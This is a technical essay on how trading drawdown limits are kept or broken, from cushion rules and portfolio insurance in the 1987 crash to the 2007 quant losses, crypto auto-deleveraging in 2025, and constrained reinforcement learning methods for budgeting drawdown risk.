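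$$J_k(z)=\max_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{+}J_{k+1}\!\left(\frac{v^{+}}{w^{+}}\right)\right],$$

$$v^{+}=z+\bigl[z-(1-d_{\max})\bigr](\gamma\cdot x-\varepsilon\cdot|\gamma|),\qquad w^{+}=\max(1,v^{+}).$$

Here $v^{+}$ and $w^{+}$ are the next account value and the next peak, both in units of the current peak. An account that starts at $V_0$ has a best expected final value of $V_0J_0(1)$. If returns depend on the past, a policy would need market data as well as the ratio $z$ to find the best direction, but the safety test would be the same.

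### Exposure no larger than the cushion

The −12 per cent figure is an assumption. A trader who does not want to rely on it can assume a worst return of −100 per cent, because a long position without borrowing can lose at most its full value. The largest safe exposure is then the cushion itself.

De Franco, Nicolle and Pham (2020), in *Discrete-time portfolio optimization under maximum drawdown constraint with partial information*, proved that if asset prices can fall almost to zero and rise without bound, guaranteeing the limit requires holding no short positions and keeping total long positions within the cushion. If the long positions together exceed the cushion, all the assets could fall far enough to cause a breach. Any short position could also cause a breach if the asset's price rose far enough.

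An account of 100 at its peak, with a 10 per cent limit, could therefore hold 10 in shares and 90 in cash. If the shares become worthless, the account stands at 90, exactly at the limit. If they fall by half, the account stands at 95 with a cushion of 5, which matches the 5 left in shares. Neither losses nor gains that only bring the account back towards its old high ever force a sale.

Gains that set a new high force the investor to sell, because the floor follows the running maximum. If the shares double, the account reaches 110, the floor rises to 99 and the cushion is 11, but the shares are now worth 20. The investor has to sell 9 worth of shares. If the investor does nothing and the shares then lose everything, the account falls from 110 to 90, a drawdown of 18.2 per cent. If the floor were fixed in advance, the investor could leave the holding alone, because the shares and the cushion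 would rise and fall by the same amount.

This version of the limit requires safe cash and the ability to trim the holding after gains, but no forecast of returns. Whether a breach is recorded still depends on how often someone values the account. If the shares double and then collapse between two trades, an observer who saw the high of 110 would record a breach, but one who valued the account only at each trade would not.

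De Franco and colleagues trained neural networks to invest under such a rule, with a 30 per cent limit, three risky assets and 24 trading dates in a year. The inputs were the ratio of the account to its peak and estimates of the assets' average returns. On 1,000 simulated paths, a network that updated its estimates as prices arrived had an average return of 9.3 per cent and a worst drawdown of 11.7 per cent. A network that treated its initial estimates as certain averaged 6.4 per cent, with a worst drawdown of 27.2 per cent. Splitting the cushion equally between the assets averaged 3.9 per cent, with a worst drawdown of 21.8 per cent. When the team varied the uncertainty about average returns, the worst drawdown of any version was 29.5 per cent, within the limit.

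Training penalised the networks for exposure above the cushion, and in these simulations they learned to stay within it. But a penalty does not guarantee that they will do so on unfamiliar inputs. The limit would be built in if the network produced non-negative shares that sum to at most one, and these were multiplied by the cushion to set exposure.

### The cost in return

A hard limit is expensive if the assumed losses are large. If shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than cash, an investor who holds at most 10 per cent of the account in shares gains about half a point a year more than from cash alone. Assuming a worst return of −12 per cent allows more than eight times as much exposure, but then a single bad day can use up the whole cushion.

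Exposure must be zero at the floor. Any risky position could lose money under the assumed returns, and any loss there would breach the limit. This applies to every policy that keeps a hard limit, however good its forecasts, because the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

The account recovers slowly from just above the floor. Suppose the asset in the earlier example falls by 10.8 per cent in a day while the account has an exposure of 83.3. The account drops to 91, and the cushion of 1 permits an exposure of only 8.3. If the asset then gains 1 per cent every day and the trader always holds the largest safe position, the account needs 29 days to get back to 100. By then the asset is 19 per cent above its price before the fall.

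With half the largest multiple, the account holds 41.7 at its peak, and the worst supported return leaves a cushion of 5 instead of none. Each further return of that size halves the cushion again, so no number of them exhausts it. The smaller multiple also means a smaller gain if the market rises from the start.

Interest on cash helps very little. Hsieh (2023), in *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading*, included it in the rule and found the largest long position, as a share of the account, to be

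$$\frac{C/V+r}{a+r},$$

where *r* is the interest rate per period and *a* the size of the worst supported loss. At the floor, with interest of 1 per cent a year and a worst daily loss of 12 per cent, this comes to about 0.02 per cent of the account. In practice the rule turns into a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once losses reach a set level, and the account misses most of any rebound.

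Hsieh and Barmish saw this happen with Tesla shares in 2014. They took the range of possible returns from 60 trading days, chose the multiple with the best expected growth, and traded for another 60 days with a 5 per cent drawdown limit. The account gained 0.5 per cent with a drawdown of about 5 per cent, and its investment fell to zero when it hit the limit. A Kelly strategy with no limit gained 13.6 per cent with a drawdown of 22.5 per cent.

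### Simulations and later prices

Hsieh's 2026 experiment compared the best cushion policy with the best fixed-weight policy under the same hard limit. It used two exchange-traded funds, SPY, which tracks large US companies, and TLT, which holds long-dated US government bonds. Daily prices from January 2015 to July 2026 gave 2,910 pairs of returns, which the experiment treated as the only possible daily returns, each equally likely. The horizons were 21, 63 and 252 trading days, the limits ran from 0 to 60 per cent in steps of five points, and costs were 0.005 per cent of each position per day. For every positive limit, Hsieh estimated the cushion policy's expected return from 300,000 simulated paths.

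The cushion policy had the higher expected return at every positive limit and every horizon. At 21 and 63 days a nearly constant direction was enough, so the gain came from scaling positions to the cushion rather than from changing the mix as conditions changed. This is not surprising, because Hsieh had already proved that the best cushion policy can never do worse than a fixed-weight policy with the same limit, and that it does strictly better over two or more periods if the fixed-weight policy has a positive expected return after costs. The benchmark is also weak, since its fixed weights must keep it within the limit even if the worst day occurs repeatedly. The model also favours large positions because it omits interest on borrowed money and does not cap borrowing. Under a 60 per cent limit, for example, a worst return of −12 per cent would permit a holding of five times the account.

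The experiment does not test the limit out of sample. Every simulated day is a copy of one of the 2,910 days that define the support, so no path can contain a return the policy did not allow for. Running 300,000 paths makes the estimate of expected return more precise but adds no evidence about whether the next real return will be in the support.

Using observed pairs as the support is a strong assumption because it restricts which losses can happen together, as well as how large each can be. Suppose the history had only two days. On one, shares fell 12 per cent and bonds rose 4 per cent, and on the other, shares rose 3 per cent and bonds fell 6 per cent. For an account of 100 with a cushion of 10 and equal amounts in each asset, the theorem would permit 125 in shares and 125 in bonds, because the worst combined loss is 8 per cent of the amount in each. If shares and bonds then had their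 worst falls on the same day, the account would lose 22.5. A support that let the assets fall independently would have permitted only 55.6 in each.

Hsieh's 2023 paper does test the rule on later prices. The test used a fund that tracks world shares, took the range of returns from 2019, and ran from January 2020 to September 2022 with a 10 per cent limit. Over that period, which includes the crash of early 2020, the fund had a maximum drawdown of 34.2 per cent and gained 10.6 per cent. The cushion rule kept its maximum drawdown to 10.0 per cent but lost 8.4 per cent, because the account was close to its floor when the recovery began.

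To avoid this, Hsieh added a restart. When the drawdown passed 9 per cent, the system reset its recorded drawdown to zero and continued with a smaller multiple. The return rose to 21.0 per cent, and the reported maximum drawdown was again 10.0 per cent. But a restart gives up the guarantee, because an account that restarts 9 per cent below its peak and then loses another 10 per cent is 18.1 per cent below the original peak. Further restarts can take it lower.

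The limit held in the version without restarts, mainly because Hsieh used a much lower multiple than the 2019 returns allowed. The worst daily return that year was about −2.9 per cent, which would have allowed a multiple of up to 34.9. Because the account could not borrow, all multiples above 8.5 performed almost identically on the 2019 data, and Hsieh chose 8.5 out of caution. That multiple can withstand a daily fall of 11.8 per cent, four times the worst in the assumed range. With a multiple of 34.9, an account near its floor would have been unprotected against any daily fall of more than 2.9 per cent, and world share prices fell further than that on several days in March 2020.

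## Selling after losses in October 1987 and August 2007

Firms often enforce a drawdown limit by selling as losses mount. This can fail in three ways. The price may jump further between trades than the rule allows for. Even without such a jump, the order may execute late, at a much worse price, or not at all. Finally, many investors may follow similar rules, and their combined selling may cause the losses each of them wants to avoid.

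### Portfolio insurance and the multiple

Under constant proportion portfolio insurance, the multiple determines how much an investor has to sell. Suppose the investor holds *m* times the cushion *C* in shares, and the price falls by a fraction *x*. The shares are then worth *mC*(1 − *x*), and the cushion has shrunk to *C*(1 − *mx*). To restore the multiple, the investor must sell

$$mC(1-x)-mC(1-mx)=(m-1)\,x\cdot mC,$$

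which is a share (*m* − 1)*x* of the original holding. With a multiple of 1 there is nothing to sell. With a multiple of 3, a 10 per cent fall requires the sale of 20 per cent of the holding.

The portfolio insurance that US pension funds bought in the 1980s worked in much the same way. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the 1987 crash for the White House, described the procedure. A computer model based on option theory calculated the best split between shares and cash at each level of the market. The insurer reduced the share portion after a fall and increased it after a rise. Most insurers did this with index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because they were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Under a typical model, the insurer would sell more than 20 per cent of the shares after a 10 per cent fall,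 which corresponds to a multiple of about 3.

Funds that adopted the strategy typically put more money into shares as the market rose, because they expected to be able to sell them quickly.

### Loss thresholds at hedge funds

Multi-manager hedge funds divide their capital among many trading teams and set loss thresholds for each. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by eFinancialCareers, Millennium Management halves the capital of a manager with $1 billion after a loss of $50 million, and will probably dismiss the manager at $75 million. After losing $50 million, the manager is $25 million from dismissal, a third of the original distance, but still has half the capital, whereas the cushion rule would have cut the position by more.

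Other firms are less strict. eFinancialCareers' *Hedge fund Millennium spells out why zombie portfolio managers exist* describes Balyasny Asset Management as more willing to discuss losses, and Citadel as having no strict stop-loss. But Balyasny stopped several managers from trading during the sell-off of March 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Multi-strats troubled by Trump trade war*. Closures also tend to happen at the same time. Bloomberg's *BlueCrest, Millennium Pods Faced Quick Closure After Turmoil* (2024) reported that Millennium, Balyasny and BlueCrest liquidated the positions or shut the teams of at least six traders during the turmoil of early August 2024.

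### October 1987

By the close on Friday 16 October 1987, US shares had fallen about 10 per cent in three days. Investors had 60 to 90 billion dollars of shares under portfolio insurance, and after the fall the insurers' models required sales of at least 12 billion. The insurers had sold less than 4 billion. Over the weekend, an adviser told one client to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday.

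This delay used up part of the safety margin. For example, an investor with a multiple of 3 and a cushion of 100 holds shares worth 300. A 10 per cent fall reduces the cushion to 70 and the shares to 270. If the investor then sells 60, as the rule requires, a further fall of 33 per cent in the remaining 210 would use up the cushion. If the investor can sell only 20, a fall of 28 per cent in the remaining 250 would do so. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent, and futures on the S&P 500 index fell 29 per cent.

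That day portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, and three of them sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly. By midday on Tuesday, portfolio insurers' total sales since the previous Wednesday had reached about $11 billion. The Task Force estimated that their formulas required sales of $20 to $30 billion over the whole episode.

The portfolio insurers' selling pushed futures below the value of the underlying shares, so arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares. Other traders could see that the insurers were behind schedule with their selling, and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

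During some of the largest moves, nobody could trade. Two large companies' shares did not open until about 10.30 on Monday morning, an hour late, and their first prices were 17 and 19 per cent below Friday's close. Within the next hour the shares rose by 13 and 16 per cent. In the last hour of the day the Dow fell 11.2 per cent, and on Tuesday it opened 12.1 per cent higher. Orders also backed up in the New York Stock Exchange's automated system, and many executed at prices far from those on offer when investors sent them.

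The one-day fall of 22.6 per cent was also far larger than the previous worst since the early 1920s, a fall of 12.8 per cent in October 1929. A trader who took 12.8 per cent as the largest possible daily loss, and applied Hsieh's cushion rule with a 10 per cent limit, could have held 78 per cent of the account in shares when it was at its peak. If those shares had followed the Dow, the drawdown on Monday would have been 17.7 per cent.

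It is less clear how much of the crash the insurers caused. The Task Force gave them a prominent role, but it traced the first falls to a poor trade figure and a tax proposal that hurt takeover stocks. Shares in London had dropped 10 per cent by midday on Monday, before New York opened. The insurers made up more than 40 per cent of Monday's futures volume, excluding market makers on the exchange floor. The three insurers that sold shares directly made only about a tenth of the sales on the New York Stock Exchange.

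### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds with excellent records suffered losses that their risk models had not led them to expect. They ran market-neutral portfolios, which hold some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so that a general rise or fall in the market has little effect on their value. Because such funds keep their positions secret, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The paper also calculates the strategy's returns with 8:1 leverage, meaning 8 dollars of long and short positions for each dollar of capital.

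The last four columns below apply the leveraged returns to an account that stood at its peak of 100 on Monday evening, assuming the account can sell at closing prices.

| Close | Return at 2:1 (%) | Return at 8:1 (%) | Keeps 8:1 | Halves leverage on Wednesday | Sells out on Wednesday | Sells out on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 7 Aug | −1.16 | −4.64 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Wed 8 Aug | −2.83 | −11.33 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
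| Thu 9 Aug | −2.86 | −11.43 | 74.9 | 79.7 | 84.6 | 74.9 |
| Fri 10 Aug | +5.92 | +23.67 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 84.6 | 74.9 |

With a 20 per cent limit checked at each close, the account sells out on Thursday, after a drawdown of 25.1 per cent, and misses the whole rebound. A 7.5 per cent threshold like Millennium's would have triggered a day earlier, but only after the drawdown had jumped from 4.6 to 15.4 per cent in a single day. Holding on gave the best result, but no manager could have known on Thursday evening that it would. Many also had no choice, because their lenders set their own limits.

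A firm with spare capital can do the opposite of what a stop rule requires. During the sell-off of March 2025, Citadel gave more capital to about a quarter of its US equity managers. Fidelity's *Hedge fund Citadel reduces March losses, source says* reported that Citadel's loss for the year shrank from 2 per cent to under 1 per cent in just over a week. One quick recovery is weak evidence for the policy, because the same decision would have deepened the loss if prices had kept falling.

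Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large market-neutral portfolios had to be sold quickly in August 2007, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Selling such a portfolio lowers the prices of the shares it owns and raises the prices of those it has bet against, which hurts every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own risk on Wednesday and Thursday, which caused further losses. Funds can lose money this way almost regardless of how good their strategy is. In Khandani and Lo's thought experiment, a popular strategy is to own every share with an odd identification number and bet against every share with an even one. If one large fund closes its positions, all the others lose money.

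This evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo called their explanation tentative. Friday's rebound supports it, because a lasting change in the companies' prospects would not have reversed so quickly. So does the calm in the wider market, where broad share indices rose on Tuesday and Wednesday. In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to date the main sell-off to the morning of Monday 6 August, before the large losses began. They also concluded that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing capital on 8 August, which left fewer buyers when other funds cut their positions.

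### Forced closing on 10 October 2025

The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 shows that a trader can lose a hedge without selling anything. The crash wiped out a record $19 billion of leveraged positions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Many were in perpetual futures, which have no expiry date and let traders bet on a coin's price while posting only a fraction of the position's value as collateral.

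*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who posts 1,000 dollars of collateral to bet 10,000 on a price rise. The exchange plans to close the position after a 9 per cent fall, while 100 dollars of collateral remain. If the price drops 12 per cent before the exchange can act, the trader loses 1,200 dollars and the exchange is 200 short. When its insurance fund cannot cover such shortfalls, the exchange closes profitable positions on the other side of the market and uses part of their gains, a procedure called auto-deleveraging.

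On the Hyperliquid exchange, auto-deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimated that it took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from profitable traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026), in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, counted about 16 successive rounds of auto-deleveraging, although exchanges had designed the procedure as a one-time last resort.

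FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* points out that this can turn a hedged portfolio into an unhedged one. Suppose a trader owns coins worth 100 and has bet on a fall with futures of the same size. If the price drops 20 per cent, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the coins. If the exchange then closes the futures, the trader is left with 80 in coins and loses 20 if the price falls by a further quarter. Every return might stay within the range assumed by a test like Hsieh's, but the trader no longer holds the hedged position that the test would have approved.

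This seems to have hurt professional traders in particular. Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash* cites a report by the exchange BitMEX that losses fell more heavily on sophisticated market makers than on retail traders. BitMEX is an interested party, but its account fits the mechanism, since market makers rely on such hedges. A stop-loss order might not have helped either. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, by the law firm Seward & Kissel, warns that there may be no market to sell into once market makers have left.

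### Why past returns miss crowded selling

A trader can allow for a larger price jump by assuming a worse return, and for poor execution by assuming higher costs. Crowded selling is harder to allow for, because its effect depends on how many other investors follow the same rule. Suppose bad news alone would lower prices by *s*. Suppose also that each 1 per cent fall triggers enough selling to lower prices by another *a* per cent. The total fall *x* then satisfies

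$$x=s+ax,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{s}{1-a}.$$

The value of *a* rises with the amount of money that follows the rule and with the rule's multiple. Assets under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987. If that had raised *a* from 0.125 to 0.5, news worth an 8 per cent fall would have lowered prices by 9.1 per cent before the growth and 16 per cent after it. These values of *a* are invented, but they show why a trader who studied earlier returns would have underestimated the danger. Returns from before investors adopted a rule do not contain the effect of their selling under it, however long the sample is.

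Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default brought down much of the bond arbitrage business. By 2007, far more money was in similar strategies and their returns had shrunk. Matching the strategy's average 1998 return at 2:1 leverage would have required almost 9:1 leverage in 2007. A risk model tuned on 1998 data would have included a famous crisis and still missed the losses of August 2007. Khandani and Lo also argue that funds applying similar methods to the same historical data tend to find the same patterns and place the same bets. Learned trading policies that share training data could crowd into the same trades for the same reason.

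### Smaller multiples, put options and trading halts

A smaller multiple helps with all three failures because the investor can withstand a larger jump and has less to sell. The last two columns below come from Paulot and Lacroze's simulation of a ten-year product with weekly trading and occasional price jumps.

| Multiple | Fall between trades that exhausts the cushion | Share of holding to sell after a 10% fall | Probability of ending below the guarantee | Average shortfall if it does |
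|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| 6 | 17% | 50% | 15.5% | 33.4% |

Any multiple above 1 still relies on an assumption about jumps. *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* (2024) calculates a multiple that prevents any breach when jump size is known, and finds that the probability of a breach rises rapidly as the error in the assumed size grows.

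An account that holds put options on its shares does not have to sell during a fall. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. With volatility of 20 per cent a year and no interest, the Black–Scholes formula values a one-year put with a strike 10 per cent below the current price at about 3.6 per cent of the shares' value. An account of 100 could then hold 73.6 in shares, 2.6 in puts on those shares and 23.8 in cash. If the owner can exercise the puts at any time, the account cannot fall below 90 during the year, however large the jump. A multiple of 1 gives the same protection without puts, but allows only 10 in shares.

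This protection costs 2.6 a year, and the owner loses that money if the market does not fall far enough. If volatility doubles to 40 per cent, the same put costs 10.6 per cent of the shares' value. Protecting a drawdown limit costs more, because the floor rises with every new high while the put's strike stays fixed, so the owner has to keep buying new puts.

The protection also depends on the put's seller being able to pay. The clearinghouse that guaranteed US options did not default in October 1987, but one of its major members needed an immediate injection of capital on Tuesday 20 October. Rumours of failures unsettled trading that day, although the Federal Reserve had promised before the market opened to supply cash. Put prices were also erratic during the crash. On the Tuesday, a put with a strike of 250 opened at 75 dollars. A put with a strike of 185, which should have been much cheaper,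 opened at 81 dollars 23 minutes later, although the index had moved by less than 2 per cent.

Buying puts does not remove crowded selling either, because the traders who sell them often hedge by selling futures as the market falls. The Task Force compared options traders' behaviour on 16 October to that of the portfolio insurers.

A trading halt gives buyers time to judge whether prices are low enough. On the Tuesday of the 1987 crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended index futures at 12.15, which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points within 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1 pm, the insurers went back to the sales that the halt had delayed, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. A halt also stops an investor close to a drawdown limit from reducing risk, and the first price after the halt may be much lower. A rule that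 keeps a hard limit therefore has to assume a worst return large enough to cover the move from the last trade before a halt to the first one after it.

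## Drawdown as a cost in a constrained Markov decision process

The cushion rule keeps a drawdown limit only if someone has assumed a large enough worst-case loss. Constrained reinforcement learning doesn't require that number. Training runs a policy through many episodes, such as simulated years, and assigns it a cost if the drawdown grows too large.

### Budget and price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a reward $r_t$ and a separate cost $c_t$ at each step *t*. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the standard problem as

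$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma_c^{\,t}c_t\Big]\le b.$$

Here π is the policy, *b* is the budget, and the discount factors γ and $\gamma_c$ give later steps less weight. Discounting the cost is a poor fit for a drawdown limit, because with a daily factor of 0.99, a breach on day 250 counts only 8 per cent as much as one at the start. $\gamma_c$ should therefore be 1, which causes no difficulty when episodes have a fixed length.

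Lagrangian training puts a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,[J_c(\pi)-b].$$

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that for a fixed λ this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_t-\lambda c_t$. Standard software can therefore do most of the work. One round of training has four steps:

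1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the policy's expected reward and expected cost from the batch.
3. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
4. Raise λ if the estimated cost was over the budget, and lower it if the cost was under:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-b)\bigr\},$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier has no further role once training ends. The finished network contains no check on the account's drawdown, only weights that produced an acceptable average cost in the training environment.

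Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017, which applies the budget inside each policy update. It uses the current batch to predict the reward and cost of similar policies. Within a trust region, a cap on how much one update can change the policy's behaviour, it then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets the budget. CPO's theory bounds how far an update can overshoot the budget. But Tangri and Calliess note that the bound leaves out estimation errors and loosens without limit as the cost's discount factor approaches 1.

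### Two policies and a 5 per cent budget

Suppose policy A earns 4 per cent a year and never breaches the drawdown limit. Policy B earns 10 per cent but has a 20 per cent chance of breaching it. If the manager uses B in a share *q* of years, chosen at random, the account earns 4 + 6*q* per cent on average and breaches with probability 20*q* per cent. If the budget allows a breach probability of 5 per cent, the best choice is *q* = 0.25, which earns 5.5 per cent.

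The multiplier at this optimum is 6/20 = 0.3 points of return per percentage point of breach probability. Economists call this a shadow price, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as the rate at which the best value improves when the constraint loosens. A budget of 6 per cent would allow B in 30 per cent of years and raise the return to 5.8 per cent.

Training reaches this mixture in an odd way. Suppose λ is 0.27 and each point over or under the budget moves it by 0.01.

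| Round | λ | A: return minus price of breaches | B: return minus price of breaches | Better policy | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 4.0 | 4.6 | B | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 4.0 | 1.6 | A | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 4.0 | 2.6 | A | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 4.0 | 3.6 | A | −0.05 |

After the fourth round, λ is back at 0.27 and the cycle repeats. Over the cycle, training picks B exactly a quarter of the time, but no single round produces the mixture. A team that deployed the policy from round 1 would have a 20 per cent chance of a breach. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) deals with this by returning a mixture of all the policies from training.

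Neural networks change gradually, so they rarely switch between two policies this cleanly, but the same cycle is a familiar problem. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier lags behind the policy's behaviour. The penalty is too weak at first and then overshoots, so training alternates between violations and excessive caution. A separate multiplier for each state can target dangerous states more precisely, but it makes these swings worse unless training includes something to damp them.

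Now suppose that B breaches with probability 40 per cent in use, twice its rate in training. Without retraining, the mixture still uses B in a quarter of years, so it breaches with probability 10 per cent, double the budget. Retraining under the new conditions would cut B's share to an eighth and the return to 4.75 per cent.

### Turning drawdown into a cost

Every way of charging for drawdown needs the running maximum in the state alongside the account value. Some need further memory.

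| Encoding | What training charges for | What it limits | Further memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Each day's drawdown, at a fixed price | Nothing, because it has no budget | None |
| Expected excess | The amount by which each day's drawdown exceeds the limit | Average total excess | None |
| First breach | One unit on the day of the first breach | Probability of a breach | Whether a breach has happened |
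| Tail average | Maximum drawdowns in the worst share of episodes | Average of those drawdowns | Worst drawdown so far |
| Peak drawdown | Each episode's maximum drawdown | Average maximum drawdown | Worst drawdown so far |

A penalty in the reward is the easiest to program. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) gives a trading agent the daily reward

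$$10^{-4}\cdot\frac{\text{change in account value}}{\text{initial account value}}-0.1\,d^2,$$

where *d* is the drawdown. Taken literally, a 10 per cent drawdown costs as much each day as a gain of 1,000 per cent would earn, so the agent should nearly always hold cash. A smaller coefficient would allow more risk, but nothing in the formula links a coefficient to a particular drawdown limit. The paper itself distinguishes this method from Lagrangian constrained optimisation.

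Counting only the drawdown above the limit makes the cost depend on the limit. With a limit of 15 per cent, a maximum drawdown of 60 per cent exceeds it by 45 points. If that happens in one year out of twenty, and the policy stays within the limit in the others, the average excess is 2.25 points. A policy that exceeds the limit by 2.25 points every year has the same average, so any budget on the average excess allows both policies or neither.

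Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested a similar constraint in a simulated driving task. An agent trained to limit its average cost kept that average just within the budget, but many episodes went over, some with more than double the budgeted cost. An agent penalized only for cost above the budget had an average excess close to zero and gave up relatively little return.

Assigning a one-time cost to the first breach lets a CMDP budget express a limit on the probability of a breach exactly. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) add a flag to the state that switches from 1 to 0 at the first violation, and assign a cost of one when it switches. An episode's total cost is therefore one if it contains any violation and zero otherwise, so the expected total cost equals the probability of a violation. An account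 that spends sixty days beyond its limit incurs the same cost as one that spends a single day there.

This encoding has two weaknesses for a trading account. If 1 per cent of episodes contain a breach, the other 99 per cent provide no training signal about what causes one. Losses after a breach also add nothing to the cost, so a policy that maximises return may then take much larger risks with what is left of the account, unless the episode ends at the breach.

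### Rare episodes and tail averages

For the worst share ε of episodes, a tail-average constraint on maximum drawdown *d\** is

$$\min_{\zeta}\Big\{\zeta+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,d^{*}-\zeta)\big]\Big\}\le b,$$

which uses the same threshold device as Chekhlov and colleagues' linear programme. Only episodes beyond the threshold contribute to the second term. Tangri and Calliess proved, under some regularity conditions, that the variance of the estimated constraint relative to its squared size is proportional to 1/(ε*N*) for *N* episodes. The effective sample is the tail share times the number of episodes. With 1,000 episodes and a 2 per cent tail it is about 20, so errors of around a fifth are to be expected. For a cost that records only whether a breach occurred, the relevant share is the breach probability itself, so estimates get worse as the policy gets safer.

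Their own method, Canary, avoids rare episodes by using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of cost across all episodes. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees that cost exceeds a limit ℓ with probability at most ε if

$$\ell-\mu\ge\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

At ε = 0.02, the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. If a policy's yearly maximum drawdown had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a 15 per cent limit would require an average maximum drawdown of at most 1 per cent, and few investors would find such a policy worth running.

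Tangri and Calliess compared methods on three simulated tasks in which total cost was allowed to exceed a limit in at most 2 per cent of episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes that exceeded the limit, averaged over the second half of 30 training runs.

| Method | Walking robot with a battery limit | Robot avoiding hazards | Icy lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 69.4 | 51.2 | 30.8 |
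| CPO with a cost for each episode over the limit | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| CPO with a tail average | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Canary | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Training cut the rates greatly, but CPO with the simple cost missed the target in all three tasks. A change of environment cannot explain this, because the team measured the rates in the same simulators used for training. Canary met the target on average in each task, but it scored only 81 on the walking task, compared with 203 for CPO with the simple cost. Assuming a normal distribution would have been much worse than either method, understating the probability of exceeding the limit on that task by a factor of about two million.

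Another option is to average the worst steps instead of the worst episodes. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that a partly Lagrangian method solves this version exactly, under conditions that include some slack in the constraints. With daily drawdown as the cost, their measure resembles CDaR and, like CDaR, handles brief crashes poorly.

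### Peak drawdown and the duality gap

Lagrangian training relies on sums of daily costs, whereas a direct limit on peak drawdown constrains a maximum. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, July 2026) proves that a peak constraint can produce a duality gap, which is a difference between the best value that an allowed policy achieves and the value that the best multiplier gives. The two values are equal in an ordinary CMDP with some slack in its budget.

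Their example has two states, one of which ends the episode. In the other, the agent can stop or continue. Stopping earns 4 at no cost. Continuing earns 8, has a cost of 0.5 and returns the agent to the same choice. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost must be at most 0.4.

| Policy | Discounted reward | Expected peak cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 4 | 0 |
| Always continue | 80 | 0.5 |
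| Stop with probability 0.2 at every step | 25.7 | 0.4 |
| Decide once: continue forever with probability 0.8, otherwise stop | 64.8 | 0.4 |

The theorem considers only policies that use the same probabilities at every step. The best of these within the limit stops with probability 0.2 and earns 25.7. No multiplier leads training to it. Below a price of 152 per unit of peak cost, always continuing looks best, and it breaks the limit. Above 152, always stopping looks best, and it earns only 4. At 152 the two tie, with a value of 64.8, far above the 25.7 that an allowed policy can earn. (The published proof has a sign slip that makes the multiplier −152, but correcting it leaves the gap unchanged.)

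In the last row of the table, an agent that decides once and sticks to its decision earns the full 64.8. The only extra information it needs is whether it has continued before. The equivalent for a trading account is to add the worst drawdown so far to the state and count only increases in it as costs. If the worst drawdown rises from zero to 4, then 7, then 12 per cent, the costs are 4, 3 and 5, which add up to the maximum. Expected maximum drawdown then becomes an ordinary CMDP cost, and this source of the gap disappears. However, a limit on the average does not limit the drawdown on each path. In the last row, four episodes out of five have a peak cost of 0.5, above the limit of 0.4.

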